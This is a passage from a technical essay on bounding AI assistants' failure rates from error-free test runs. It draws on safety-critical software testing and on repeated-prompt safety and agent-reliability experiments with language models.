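Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate itself. They look for the values of p (the failure rate), s (the share of failures the judge catches) and f (the share of good answers it wrongly flags) that best explain the human and judge labels together, but restrict s and f to ranges that the human-labelled answers make plausible. On real data, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods, and a version that treats answers separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. They also show that when failures are rare, an error in f distorts the estimate more than an equal error in s,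 and 99 times as much at a failure rate of 1%. If neither the people nor the judge found any failures, though, the method's estimate would be zero, and the tester would still need an upper bound.

### Runs picked after the fact

An unreliable system's record will contain long error-free stretches by chance. An assistant that fails on 5% of queries makes about 50 errors in 1,000 queries, and its longest error-free run averages about 87 answers. If a company reports only that run, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.4% on the failure rate, which is below the true rate. About 90% of such records contain a run of at least 59 answers, which is long enough to bring the exact 95% bound under 5%.

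Counting from a fixed start prevents this. The chance that answers 1 to 59 are all correct is 4.8%, within the 5% that the bound allows. A company that searches the whole record can also start a run of 59 after any of about 50 errors, and it needs only one of those runs to be error-free.

A company can fix a date in advance and count back from it to the most recent error, instead of counting from the first query, because the chance that the last 59 answers before that date are all correct is again 4.8%. This doesn't hold if the company waits for a good stretch and then chooses the date.

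Repeating a test until the system passes is another way of picking a run. An assistant that fails on 1% of queries has a 4.9% chance of answering 300 queries without an error, but if the company can run the test ten times with fresh queries, the chance of at least one error-free run is 40%. Littlewood and Wright (1997) note in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that a system repeatedly given tests of the same length will eventually pass, whatever its true failure rate.

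One rule for retesting a system after engineers repair a fault counts the earlier failure, which starting again with a test of the same length would ignore. The rule starts from a uniform prior and requires a given posterior probability that the failure rate is below the target. For 95% probability of a rate below 1%, the assistant needs 298 correct answers if it makes no errors, or 472 queries in total if it makes one. An error on query 100 would therefore require 372 more correct answers, which is more than the original test required, while an error on query 298 would require 174 more.

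The 95% in this rule is a posterior probability, which doesn't depend on when the tester planned to stop. It is not a confidence level, because extending a test after an error in this way would pass an assistant with a 1% failure rate more than 5% of the time. Littlewood and Wright also leave out the possibility that the repair introduces a worse fault.

### Choosing between versions on one test set

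A company can select an error-free run without searching any records, by testing several versions of its assistant on the same 300 queries and releasing one that makes no errors. The table shows how often the company would find a version to release this way if every version had a 1% failure rate and they made errors on different queries.

| Versions tried | Chance that at least one has an error-free run | Corrected 95% upper bound |
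|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.99% |
| 5 | 22% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 63% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 2.5% |

The correction divides the 5% chance of error by the number of versions, k, and solves (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05/k for p, the upper bound on the failure rate. This bound is valid even if the versions tend to fail on the same queries, but then it is higher than necessary.

The correction no longer works if developers see which answers were wrong and change the next version in response. They could fix the 300 answers one at a time, and the assistant would then pass regardless of its failure rate on other queries.

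*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of reusing a test set this way. A small language model spent 200 rounds proposing changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and each round the system accepted the change that scored best on the same 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs it accepted about 390 changes, and 75 of them (about 19%) were no improvement on 50,000 fresh examples. With another selection rule, the share was 20.7%. The reused examples also overstated the final improvement by 0.43 percentage points. That is small beside a total gain of about seven points, but a similar error would be nearly half of the assistant's 1% bound. A test set of 10,000 examples reduced the overstatement to 0.15 points, though 71 of the accepted changes were still not improvements.

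Sun and colleagues solve the problem by telling the proposing model only whether the system accepted a change. Later proposals can then depend on the test set only through the sequence of decisions, and only a limited number of sequences are possible. The method divides the 5% among all the comparisons these sequences could lead to. In the experiment, it accepted no false improvements, and the final gain was almost the same, 7.02 points compared with 7.04.

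If the assistant's developers learn only whether each version made at least one error, and stop at the first error-free version, only one sequence of results is possible before they stop. The table's correction then applies to versions developed one after another, so 20 attempts give a bound of 2.0%. A company that wants the tighter 0.99% bound can choose a version however it likes and then run it once on 300 queries that nobody has used before.

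### When the system changes

A bound applies to the system the tester ran, which includes the model, its settings, the hidden instructions the company adds to each conversation, and the surrounding software. The company can change any of these without renaming the product.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three such changes to the company's coding assistant:

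- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. For the rest of the session, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed it on 10 April.
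- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

None of this affected the API, the service through which other developers use the models, so a tester who sent 300 queries through the API would have noticed nothing. A tester who used Claude Code but started each query in a fresh session would have missed the bug in idle sessions. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the complaints in its tests or in its employees' use, and human and automated code reviews did not catch the bug.

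If a change affects only some queries, the failure rate afterward is at most the old bound plus the share of queries affected. A bug that affects 5% of queries would raise the assistant's bound from 1% to 6%. A change in the default amount of reasoning can affect every query, and then the old run gives no bound.

The tester can reuse the same 300 queries on the changed system, as long as nobody used them to develop the change. If all the answers are correct again, the bound is 0.99% for the new system. A company that changes its assistant every week would need 299 error-free answers a week to keep the bound under 1%.

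## What safety-critical software taught about failure-free testing

Engineers who write software for reactors and aircraft had to interpret error-free runs decades before anyone tested a language model. Their systems must almost never fail, so a successful test has no failures. If a system acts only when something else has gone wrong, as an emergency shutdown system does, they call its failure rate the probability of failure on demand.

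### The reactor test at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can shut the reactor down in an emergency. The primary one runs on software, the secondary one on simpler hardware, and either is enough on its own. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the software's licensing in the early 1990s. The original target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The evidence included the quality of the production process and analysis of the finished code, but nuclear experts could not agree that it supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands was acceptable, partly because the hardware system could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted the software on that basis.

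The utility company also volunteered a statistical demonstration, separate from the licensing, which Littlewood and Wright describe. A demand was a sequence of sensor readings that should make the system shut the reactor down. To generate one, the testers picked a random scenario, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and then details such as the size and location of the break, using the probabilities the engineers expected in real operation. The testers planned to run 5,000 demands without a failure. It takes 4,603 failure-free demands to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, or 4,602 for a 99% probability starting from a uniform prior. Showing the original target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands would have taken about 46,000.

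A failure rate of 0.1% has different consequences for a reactor's shutdown software than for an AI assistant. If the reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, the software fails about once in 1,000 years, and the hardware system is there as a backup. An assistant with the same failure rate that answers a million queries a day makes about 1,000 mistakes a day.

### What to do when a failure ends the run

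Nobody wanted to license a reactor whose software had a known fault, so if the software failed during the test, the engineers would have to repair it. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the test. This looks strict because the demands handled before the failure don't count.

Littlewood and Wright's retesting rule counts those demands and the failure, and assumes that the repair left the failure rate unchanged. Whether the rule is stricter than starting over depends on how the target is worded. The table shows how many more error-free demands the software needs after its first failure, for two targets that each take 4,602 demands if none fails.

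| First failure on demand | Start afresh | Count everything: 99% probability that the failure rate is below 0.1% | Count everything: 90% chance of no failure in the next 500 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,449 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,450 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,417 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,848 |

If the target is a limit on the failure rate, counting all demands, including the failure, is stricter than starting afresh only when the failure comes before demand 2,033. If the target is a forecast about future demands, counting all of them is always stricter. This is because the forecast depends mainly on the average of the posterior, which one failure in n demands doubles from about 1/n to 2/n, while the posterior's 99% limit rises only from 4.6/n to 6.6/n.

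Littlewood and Wright prefer the forecast because an operator wants to know whether the system will work over the coming year. By Laplace's formula, the assistant's 300 correct answers give it an even chance of getting the next 300 right. If answer 300 had been wrong, the assistant would have needed another 424 correct answers to have an even chance of getting the following 300 right.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

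Aircraft have much stricter targets. A common one for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much testing such a target requires. Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. It survives a test of t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀). Starting from a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, the posterior after an error-free test is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving a further t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over this posterior:

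∫₀^∞ t₀e^(−λt₀) × e^(−λt) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

If a system has run without error for some number of hours, a tester with no other knowledge can give it an even chance of running error-free for the same number again. For an even chance of a billion error-free hours, the tester must therefore first observe a billion, which is about 114,000 years.

A tester with other knowledge still learns little from a short test. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who runs a system for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has a 50% chance of running for a million more. In their example, the observer must have believed before the test that the system had a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, so the test added only four percentage points.

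A development method's good record doesn't show that its next system will be ultra-reliable either. If a method has produced ten ultra-reliable systems in ten attempts, Laplace's rule gives the next one an 11/12 chance of being ultra-reliable. The chance that it isn't is about 8%, which is far more than one in a billion.

Engineers know that some complex systems are extremely reliable because they have watched many copies in use. Littlewood and Strigini's example is the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Under that limit, one hour of downtime uses up 20 years' allowance. Few customers can wait for such a record before using a product, and the switches' own record did not rule out the outage.

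Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating how long testing would take. If a system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, its first failure is expected after 1.14 million years of testing one copy, or 114 years of testing 10,000 copies at once. They then examined several ways to shorten the testing.

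One approach is to extrapolate from bugs already fixed. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.077% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend in which each fix cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

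Another approach is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs in 1986, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini point out that inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. Testers also can't safely infer independence from seeing no joint failures. In Butler and Finelli's example, versions fail together once in 10 million hours, where independence would imply once in 10 billion, yet a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

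Their calculation also shows why the Sizewell test was feasible. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a first failure is 1.14 million years for a system that runs ten times a second but 16 days for one that runs once a month. Unlike flight controls, which run continuously, a reactor's protection system has to respond to few demands, and a simulator can generate years' worth of them quickly.

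People have since cited Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper for the claim that no one can establish a software failure rate below a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they denied setting a fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can do. The 1993 paper does mention 1 in 10,000, but as the lowest failure rate that British nuclear guidelines allowed anyone to assume for safety-critical software.

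### The least favourable prior

If testing supplies only part of the confidence needed, the rest has to come from the prior. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine test results with a prior and with information about how often each input occurs. A tester can then revise the estimate when the mix of inputs changes, for example when people reuse the software in a new setting.

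Suppose that 270 of the assistant's 300 queries were short questions and 30 involved long documents, and that the tester gives each kind its own uniform prior. By Laplace's rule, the next short question fails with probability 1/272 and the next long document with probability 1/32. The overall probability of failure is 0.64% if long documents make up a tenth of use, and 1.7% if they make up half. The 0.64% figure is nearly twice the 1/302 that comes from treating all the queries alike, because each uniform prior adds one imaginary failure. Dividing the queries more finely would raise the figure again.

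Few experts can state a complete prior, but many can say something like "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%". During the Sizewell licensing, some people seemed to reason informally from such statements. They were fairly confident that the software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so they claimed only 1 in 1,000 and treated that as the true rate. Bishop and colleagues asked when this is justified. Their method, now called conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior that fits the expert's statement and uses the one that gives the highest predictive failure probability.

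Before any test, the worst prior for the 90% statement puts 90% of its probability on a failure rate of exactly 0.1% and the other 10% on a system that always fails:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.09%.

To justify a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 before testing, an expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of that 1 in 1,000 comes from the expert's remaining 0.09% doubt.

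An error-free run changes the worst case, because a system that always fails cannot produce one. After the assistant's 300 correct answers, the doubtful 10% does most damage at some intermediate failure rate z, which has to be high enough to matter and low enough to survive the test. The predictive failure probability is

[0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999³⁰⁰ + 0.1 × z × (1 − z)³⁰⁰] / [0.9 × 0.999³⁰⁰ + 0.1 × (1 − z)³⁰⁰].

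This reaches its maximum of 0.113%, or about 1 in 880, at z = 0.44%. The table shows the same calculation for other confidence levels.

| Confidence beforehand that the failure rate is at most 0.1% | Worst case before the test | After 300 correct answers | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.05% | 0.193% | 0.109% |
| 90% | 10.09% | 0.113% | 0.101% |
| 99% | 1.10% | 0.101% | 0.100% |

These figures are lower than Laplace's 0.33%, even though the method assumes the worst, because the expert claims far more than the run can support. Under a uniform prior, 300 correct answers give only a 26% probability that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. If the expert has no good grounds for the 90%, the reassuring figures rest on an unsupported opinion.

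However long the run, the worst case stays above 0.1%, because the expert has given no reason to put any probability on lower rates. It can fall further only if the expert adds something, such as a nonzero probability that the system never fails.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the method to several statements at once and to tests with failures. They divide the possible failure rates into intervals, and the assessor assigns a probability to each. The least favourable prior puts all of each interval's probability at a single point, usually one of the interval's ends.

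Salako and Muhammad show how much a full prior reduces the testing needed. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 error-free demands give a 99% chance that the next 46 will all succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and anything higher. Under the worst prior with those probabilities, the same forecast takes 46,861 error-free demands.

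In the worst case, a single failure can make an expert's stated confidence useless. Suppose that one of the assistant's 300 answers had been wrong and that the expert had said only "90% sure that the rate is at most 0.1%". That statement allows a prior that puts the whole 90% on "never fails", which the error rules out. All the probability would then move to the rates covered by the other 10%, which could be close to 100%, and no number of later correct answers would improve this worst case. The expert can prevent this by also stating a lower limit, such as being 80% sure that the rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

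All of these calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao apply the same worst-case method to that assumption and find that a small doubt about independence eventually destroys confidence.

### The case against software statistics

Some engineers reject the whole approach. An old objection is that software is deterministic, so a program that fails on an input will always fail on it and there is nothing random to measure. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas answer in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (2024) that a deterministic program can still be unpredictable. Bishop and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the inputs, because nobody knows beforehand which ones cause failures or when they will arrive.

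Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, make a better objection, that the probability of failure is rarely the same on every run. One of their examples is a program that works 65,535 times and then is certain to fail on the next run because a counter overflows. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

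Ladkin (2022) argues in reply, in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, that both examples break the rules of the method. A tester has to define a trial, and each trial has to start from the same state. If the system resets its counter before every trial, the overflow never happens. In the other example the date is an input, and a test without a leap day supports no claim about leap days. If the testers had given the program random dates, each trial would have had a 1 in 1,461 chance of failing, and about 4,400 trials would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault. After 300 error-free random dates, an upper bound of 0.99% on the failure rate would have been correct.

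Ladkin's reply successfully defends the mathematics, but Daniels and Tudor are right that testers can easily miss something the software depends on. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not use satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Ladkin also agrees with Daniels and Tudor that nobody should take the required number of error-free runs from the table in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 without checking that the conditions hold.

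Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on good engineering practice and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They cite nearly 30 years of experience with the aviation software standard DO-178B and its successor, which set no numerical failure rates for software. They report that in that time no airliner in passenger service was lost because software built to these standards failed to implement its requirements correctly.

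This is a strong record, but it depends on what counts as a failure. Daniels and Tudor leave out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which passengers would count as failures. They do so because the software met its requirements, even though the requirements were unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini add that a dispute over which practices lead to fewer accidents is itself about probabilities, so rejecting the numbers does not avoid the question of probability.

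### Applying the lessons to language models

Ladkin's 2015 paper lists conditions that must hold before the statistics of failure-free testing can be used. Each trial has to start in a known state, the test inputs must have the same distribution as those in future use, and the testers have to detect every failure.

A language model can meet the first condition more easily than much ordinary software because each query can start in a fresh session. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, a trial has to cover everything from one reset to the next.

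The bound still holds when an assistant samples its answers, because each trial draws a query and an answer together. Sampling also removes the objection that software failures are never random, but it makes repairs harder to check. Engineers can rerun a deterministic program on the input that broke it and see at once whether the repair worked. An assistant that fails on a prompt 10% of the time will usually answer it correctly on the next run even if nobody has repaired anything. It takes 29 correct answers in a row to rule out a 10% failure rate on that prompt with 95% confidence.

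Open-ended inputs are a bigger problem. The Sizewell testers could draw on long experience of reactors to list the kinds of accident and give each a probability, but nobody has such a list for an AI assistant. The nearest case in Ladkin's paper is an operating system, where one trial is everything that happens between start-up and shutdown. Ladkin concludes that a statistical evaluation is close to infeasible, because the same sequences of inputs would have to occur in future use, and hardly any sequence occurs twice.

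That demand is too strict, because a random sample supports a bound even if no query in it recurs, as long as future queries come from the same distribution. The operating system's record is hard to apply in practice because it comes from other people's use of the system. An assistant's provider can draw test queries from its own recent traffic, although that traffic changes over time, unlike the physics of a reactor.

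The reactor case is least helpful as a guide to detecting failures, because the parties at Sizewell accepted that they could tell whether the system had handled each demand correctly, and they had only 5,000 to check. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging outputs now mattered more. Language models are an extreme case. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million at 95% confidence, a company needs about three million error-free answers, which are easy to generate but far too many for people to check.

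At Sizewell, a weaker claim about the software was acceptable because there was a second system. A company could likewise have another model check the assistant's answers. If the assistant fails on at most 1% of queries and the checker misses 1% of errors, multiplying the two rates gives a maximum of 1 in 10,000 queries on which a wrong answer reaches the user. This is valid only if the checker is no worse on the queries that the assistant gets wrong, and Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to doubt that. If the checker missed half of those errors, the rate could be as high as 1 in 200. The company can measure the combined failure rate by testing the pair as one system, but 300 error-free results would again give a bound of 0.99%.

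## Experiments that run the same prompts many times

If an assistant answers one question correctly five times in a row, that is, in theory, only weak evidence about the sixth answer. The 95% upper bound on that prompt's failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, and by Laplace's rule the chance that the next answer is wrong is 1 in 7, or 14%. Both figures are based only on the five answers, and researchers can check them by asking the same question many more times.

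### Five answers, then 150

In the largest check, Broadwater and Broadwater gave 5,694 prompts to two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. Each model answered every prompt five times and then, in a separate run, 150 times. The prompts come from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark that covers risks named in regulations and company policies, so a failure here is a harmful answer or an inadequate refusal rather than a factual mistake.

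| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate, 5 answers per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Overall failure rate, 150 answers per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of those, prompts with a failure in the 150 answers | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The overall rate hardly changed, but nearly one in six of the prompts that had shown no failures with Qwen later failed. Both results are to be expected. If 100 prompts each fail on 1% of answers and each is run five times, about 95 will show no failures and about five will show one, which looks like a 20% failure rate. All 100 estimates are wrong, but their average is still 1%.

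The number of prompts that have failed at least once can only grow as the tester collects more answers. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of showing a failure in five answers and a 78% chance in 150. One that fails once in 1,000 answers has only a 14% chance even in 150, so a longer run would probably have found more than 790. The 16% is specific to 150 answers and doesn't approximate any final figure.

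In the same data, failure rates varied widely between prompts. If every prompt had failed on 7.5% of Qwen's answers, about 1,840 prompts would have failed at least once in the short run and practically all 5,694 in the long one. In fact, 771 did in the short run and 1,554 in the long one. Those 1,554 prompts failed on about 28% of their answers on average, while the other 4,140 never failed.

### What five clean answers predicted

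The short run also gives a rough limit on how many of the clean prompts would have failed on a sixth answer. A prompt with failure probability p fails exactly once in five answers with probability 5p(1 − p)⁴. It gives five good answers and then a failure with probability p(1 − p)⁵, which is less than a fifth as large. So the number of clean prompts that fail on a sixth answer should be less than a fifth of the number that failed exactly once in five.

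Qwen failed 771 prompts about 2,135 times in total, and at most five times each, so at most 430 prompts can have failed exactly once. A fifth of 430 is 86, which is 1.7% of the 4,923 clean prompts. The same calculation gives 0.2% for Gemma. Laplace's 14% is therefore at least eight times too high for the average clean prompt with Qwen and more than 60 times too high with Gemma.

The uniform prior behind Laplace's rule assumes that prompts are spread evenly over all failure probabilities. These models rarely or never fail on most prompts, so a prompt with no observed errors is much more likely to have a low failure rate than the rule implies. The 45% bound is still valid for any prompt considered alone, but a tester who has results for thousands of other prompts can use them to make a better estimate.

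Suppose the assistant's 300 correct answers came from 60 prompts, asked five times each, and that it was as reliable as Gemma. The chance that none of 60 randomly chosen prompts would produce a failure is (5,610/5,694)⁶⁰, or 41%. With 300 different prompts, the chance would be 15% at Gemma's overall failure rate of 0.63%. After the error-free run on 60 prompts, the next answer to any of them would fail at most about 0.2% of the time on average, but if the tester asked each prompt another 150 times, about two of the 60 would fail at least once.

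### Clean prompts that resemble failing ones

A tester who gets five clean answers to a prompt can also use the prompt's text to judge whether it may fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict failures from a numerical summary of a prompt's meaning and 35 simple features of its text, such as its length. They used only the five-answer results for training, and the program scored each prompt without having been trained on the results of any prompt with the same intent. They then ranked the prompts with five clean answers by score.

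For Qwen, 40.8% of the prompts in the riskiest tenth failed in the long run, compared with 13.3% of the rest. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.4%. A much simpler method, which ranks each clean prompt by its similarity to the five failed prompts most like it, did nearly as well.

So the forecast for the sixth answer can differ between two prompts that each have five clean answers. If similar prompts have failed, the next answer is more likely to fail than you would expect from the prompt's own record. But a low risk score is weak reassurance, since three quarters of Qwen's later failures came from prompts outside the riskiest tenth. Broadwater and Broadwater use the scores only to decide which prompts to test further, not as probabilities. They did not test whether the method works outside the benchmark.

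The method doesn't help after an error-free run like the assistant's. None of the 300 answers failed, so the tester has no failing prompts to compare the others with and would have to take some from an earlier version or another model.

### How the judge affects the count

GPT-4o mini, which graded all these answers, matched a human's labels on only 80% of a sample of 200 and caught 76% of the failures. Of the 100 answers it labelled safe, the human counted 19 as failures.

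The judge flagged 45% of the sample but only 7.5% of Qwen's answers and 0.6% of Gemma's in the main runs. The sample therefore contains far more suspect answers than a random one would, and its error rates may not apply to the main runs. But if 19% of all the answers labelled safe were failures, Qwen's failure rate would be about 24%, about three times the recorded rate.

A judge that misses failures can also make a bad prompt look error-free. If it misses a random 24% of failures, a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 68% chance of recording a failure in 150 answers, compared with 78% if the judge catches every failure. If the judge always misses a particular kind of failure, repeating the prompt will not detect that kind.

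False alarms have the opposite effect, and they matter more in longer runs because one flag in 150 answers makes a prompt count as failing. In the sample, the human accepted 17 of the 90 answers that the judge flagged. If the judge wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, about 14% of prompts that never fail would be counted as failing after 150 answers, which is close to Qwen's 16%.

Gemma's results make this explanation unlikely. Only 3.8% of its clean prompts had a failure in the long run, so even if all of those were false alarms, the judge wrongly flagged no more than about one answer in 3,900. At that rate, false alarms would explain about a quarter of Qwen's 790 prompts. This is only a rough limit, because the judge may misread the two models' answers at different rates. A person could settle the question by reading the flagged answers to those 790 prompts.

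### Ninety prompts at three temperatures

In February 2026 Keita Broadwater published a smaller test in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. It used 90 AIR-Bench prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, as an ordinary benchmark might. It then answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

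At temperature 0, Gemma failed on 19.5% of the answers in the long run and GPT-OSS on 7.8%. Most of Gemma's failures were answers that did not clearly refuse a harmful request, and most of GPT-OSS's were incoherent text. The rates are 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS if only harmful answers count, and 19.5% and 1.7% if unclear refusals also count but incoherent text does not. Gemma's rate is therefore between 2.5 and 11 times GPT-OSS's, depending on what counts as a failure.

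Temperature mattered less. As it rose from 0 to 0.8, the failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma changed little, but GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to about 3%, so a tester cannot assume that the lowest temperature is the safest.

The study presents its results as evidence that shallow tests understate risk. In the three-answer test, Gemma scored 0.978 on a scale where a safe answer earns 1, an unclear refusal 0.5 and a harmful answer 0. The answers in its long run would average 0.876 on the same scale. But the larger experiment shows that asking more times does not raise an average failure rate, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap of about six standard errors, so something else must have differed between the two runs. The study also found that fewer prompts had a perfect record in the longer test, which is expected from asking more often.

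The study treats the independence of its answers as a practical approximation. Shared model state, rate limits or temporary conditions on the provider's servers could make repeated answers correlated, and the study's uncertainty estimates would then be too optimistic. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a conference version of the work, reports a check that each combination of prompt and temperature had produced 100 separate answers, with no duplicated or batched outputs. This rules out a server that returns stored copies, but not subtler kinds of dependence.

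Gemma has three measured failure rates from experiments with different prompts and settings: 19.5% on these 90 prompts, about 5.5% on another set that the February study used for calibration, and 0.63% on the 5,694 prompts of the larger experiment. Instructions can matter just as much. When Broadwater and Broadwater gave Qwen 313 prompts from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, a short safety instruction cut its failure rate from 6.2% to 0.6%. A failure rate quoted for "Gemma" without the prompts and instructions used leaves out most of what determines it.

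All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current assistants. But with any model, if some prompts are more likely to fail than others, the overall failure rate can hold steady while repeated runs produce failures on more and more prompts.

### Repeated questions with right and wrong answers

For *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of 198 GPQA science questions 100 times at temperature 0. It was right all 100 times on about 30% of the questions, at least 90 times on about 36%, and more than 50 times on about 47%.

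They also changed the wording from "Please answer the following question" to "I order you to answer the following question". The overall results were not significantly different, but on single questions the share of correct answers moved by as much as 63 percentage points, up on some and down on others. These were the largest changes among 198 questions, so chance exaggerates them somewhat, but differences of that size in 100 answers are far too large to be due to chance alone.

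GPT-4o is a 2024 model without the step-by-step reasoning of newer models, but those also vary between attempts. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 attempted each of 100 questions 20 times and solved many of them only a few times.

### Agents that have to succeed every time

When an AI agent carries out a multi-step task, such as changing a flight booking, the customer needs it to work on the first try. Evaluators therefore report the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, usually written pass^k.

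Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran an agent based on GPT-4o mini five times on each of 50 airline customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded on 29.6% of all attempts, but it succeeded all five times on only four of the 50 tasks (8.0%). If every task had had the same 29.6% chance of success, it would have been expected to do so on only about 0.2% of them. The agent was much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

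Their figures for two, three and four successes in a row were 16.8%, 11.6% and 9.2%. Dividing each figure by the one before gives the chance that a task with a clean record so far succeeds again, so the data directly measure what a short clean run is worth:

| Successes in a row so far | Measured chance that the next attempt fails | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 43% | 33% |
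| 2 | 31% | 25% |
| 3 | 21% | 20% |
| 4 | 13% | 17% |

Laplace's rule works quite well here, although it greatly overestimated the failure rate of clean prompts in the safety experiment. This agent's chance of success varies widely from task to task, which is roughly what a uniform prior assumes. The last rows are based on only a few tasks. If the 50 tasks are a random sample, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the 8.0% runs from 2.2% to 19.2%.

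In 78% of the failures, the agent left the wrong result in the airline's database and no tool reported an error. A customer who judged success by whether the agent seemed to finish would have recorded a much longer error-free run than actually occurred.

GPT-4o mini is an old, cheap model, but recent models also show a gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. A program checked the final state of the records after every attempt. The table shows results for four of the models.

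| Model | Success on a single attempt | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 65.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 80.5% | 6.1% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but 78% of GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts were on tasks it passed every time, compared with 23% of Kimi-K3's. After one success on a task, there is therefore much better reason to expect GPT-6 Astra to succeed again than Kimi-K3.

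These attempts are not exact repeats, because another model played the customer and could word its replies differently each time. Some of the variation therefore comes from the customer. Li and colleagues also count technical errors as failures. Both choices are reasonable for estimating what users would experience.

### The sampling error of all-of-k measures

A measure that requires k successes in a row is harder to estimate than a plain success rate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give exact formulas for its sampling error. If a task succeeded s times in n attempts, the unbiased estimate of the chance of k successes in a row is

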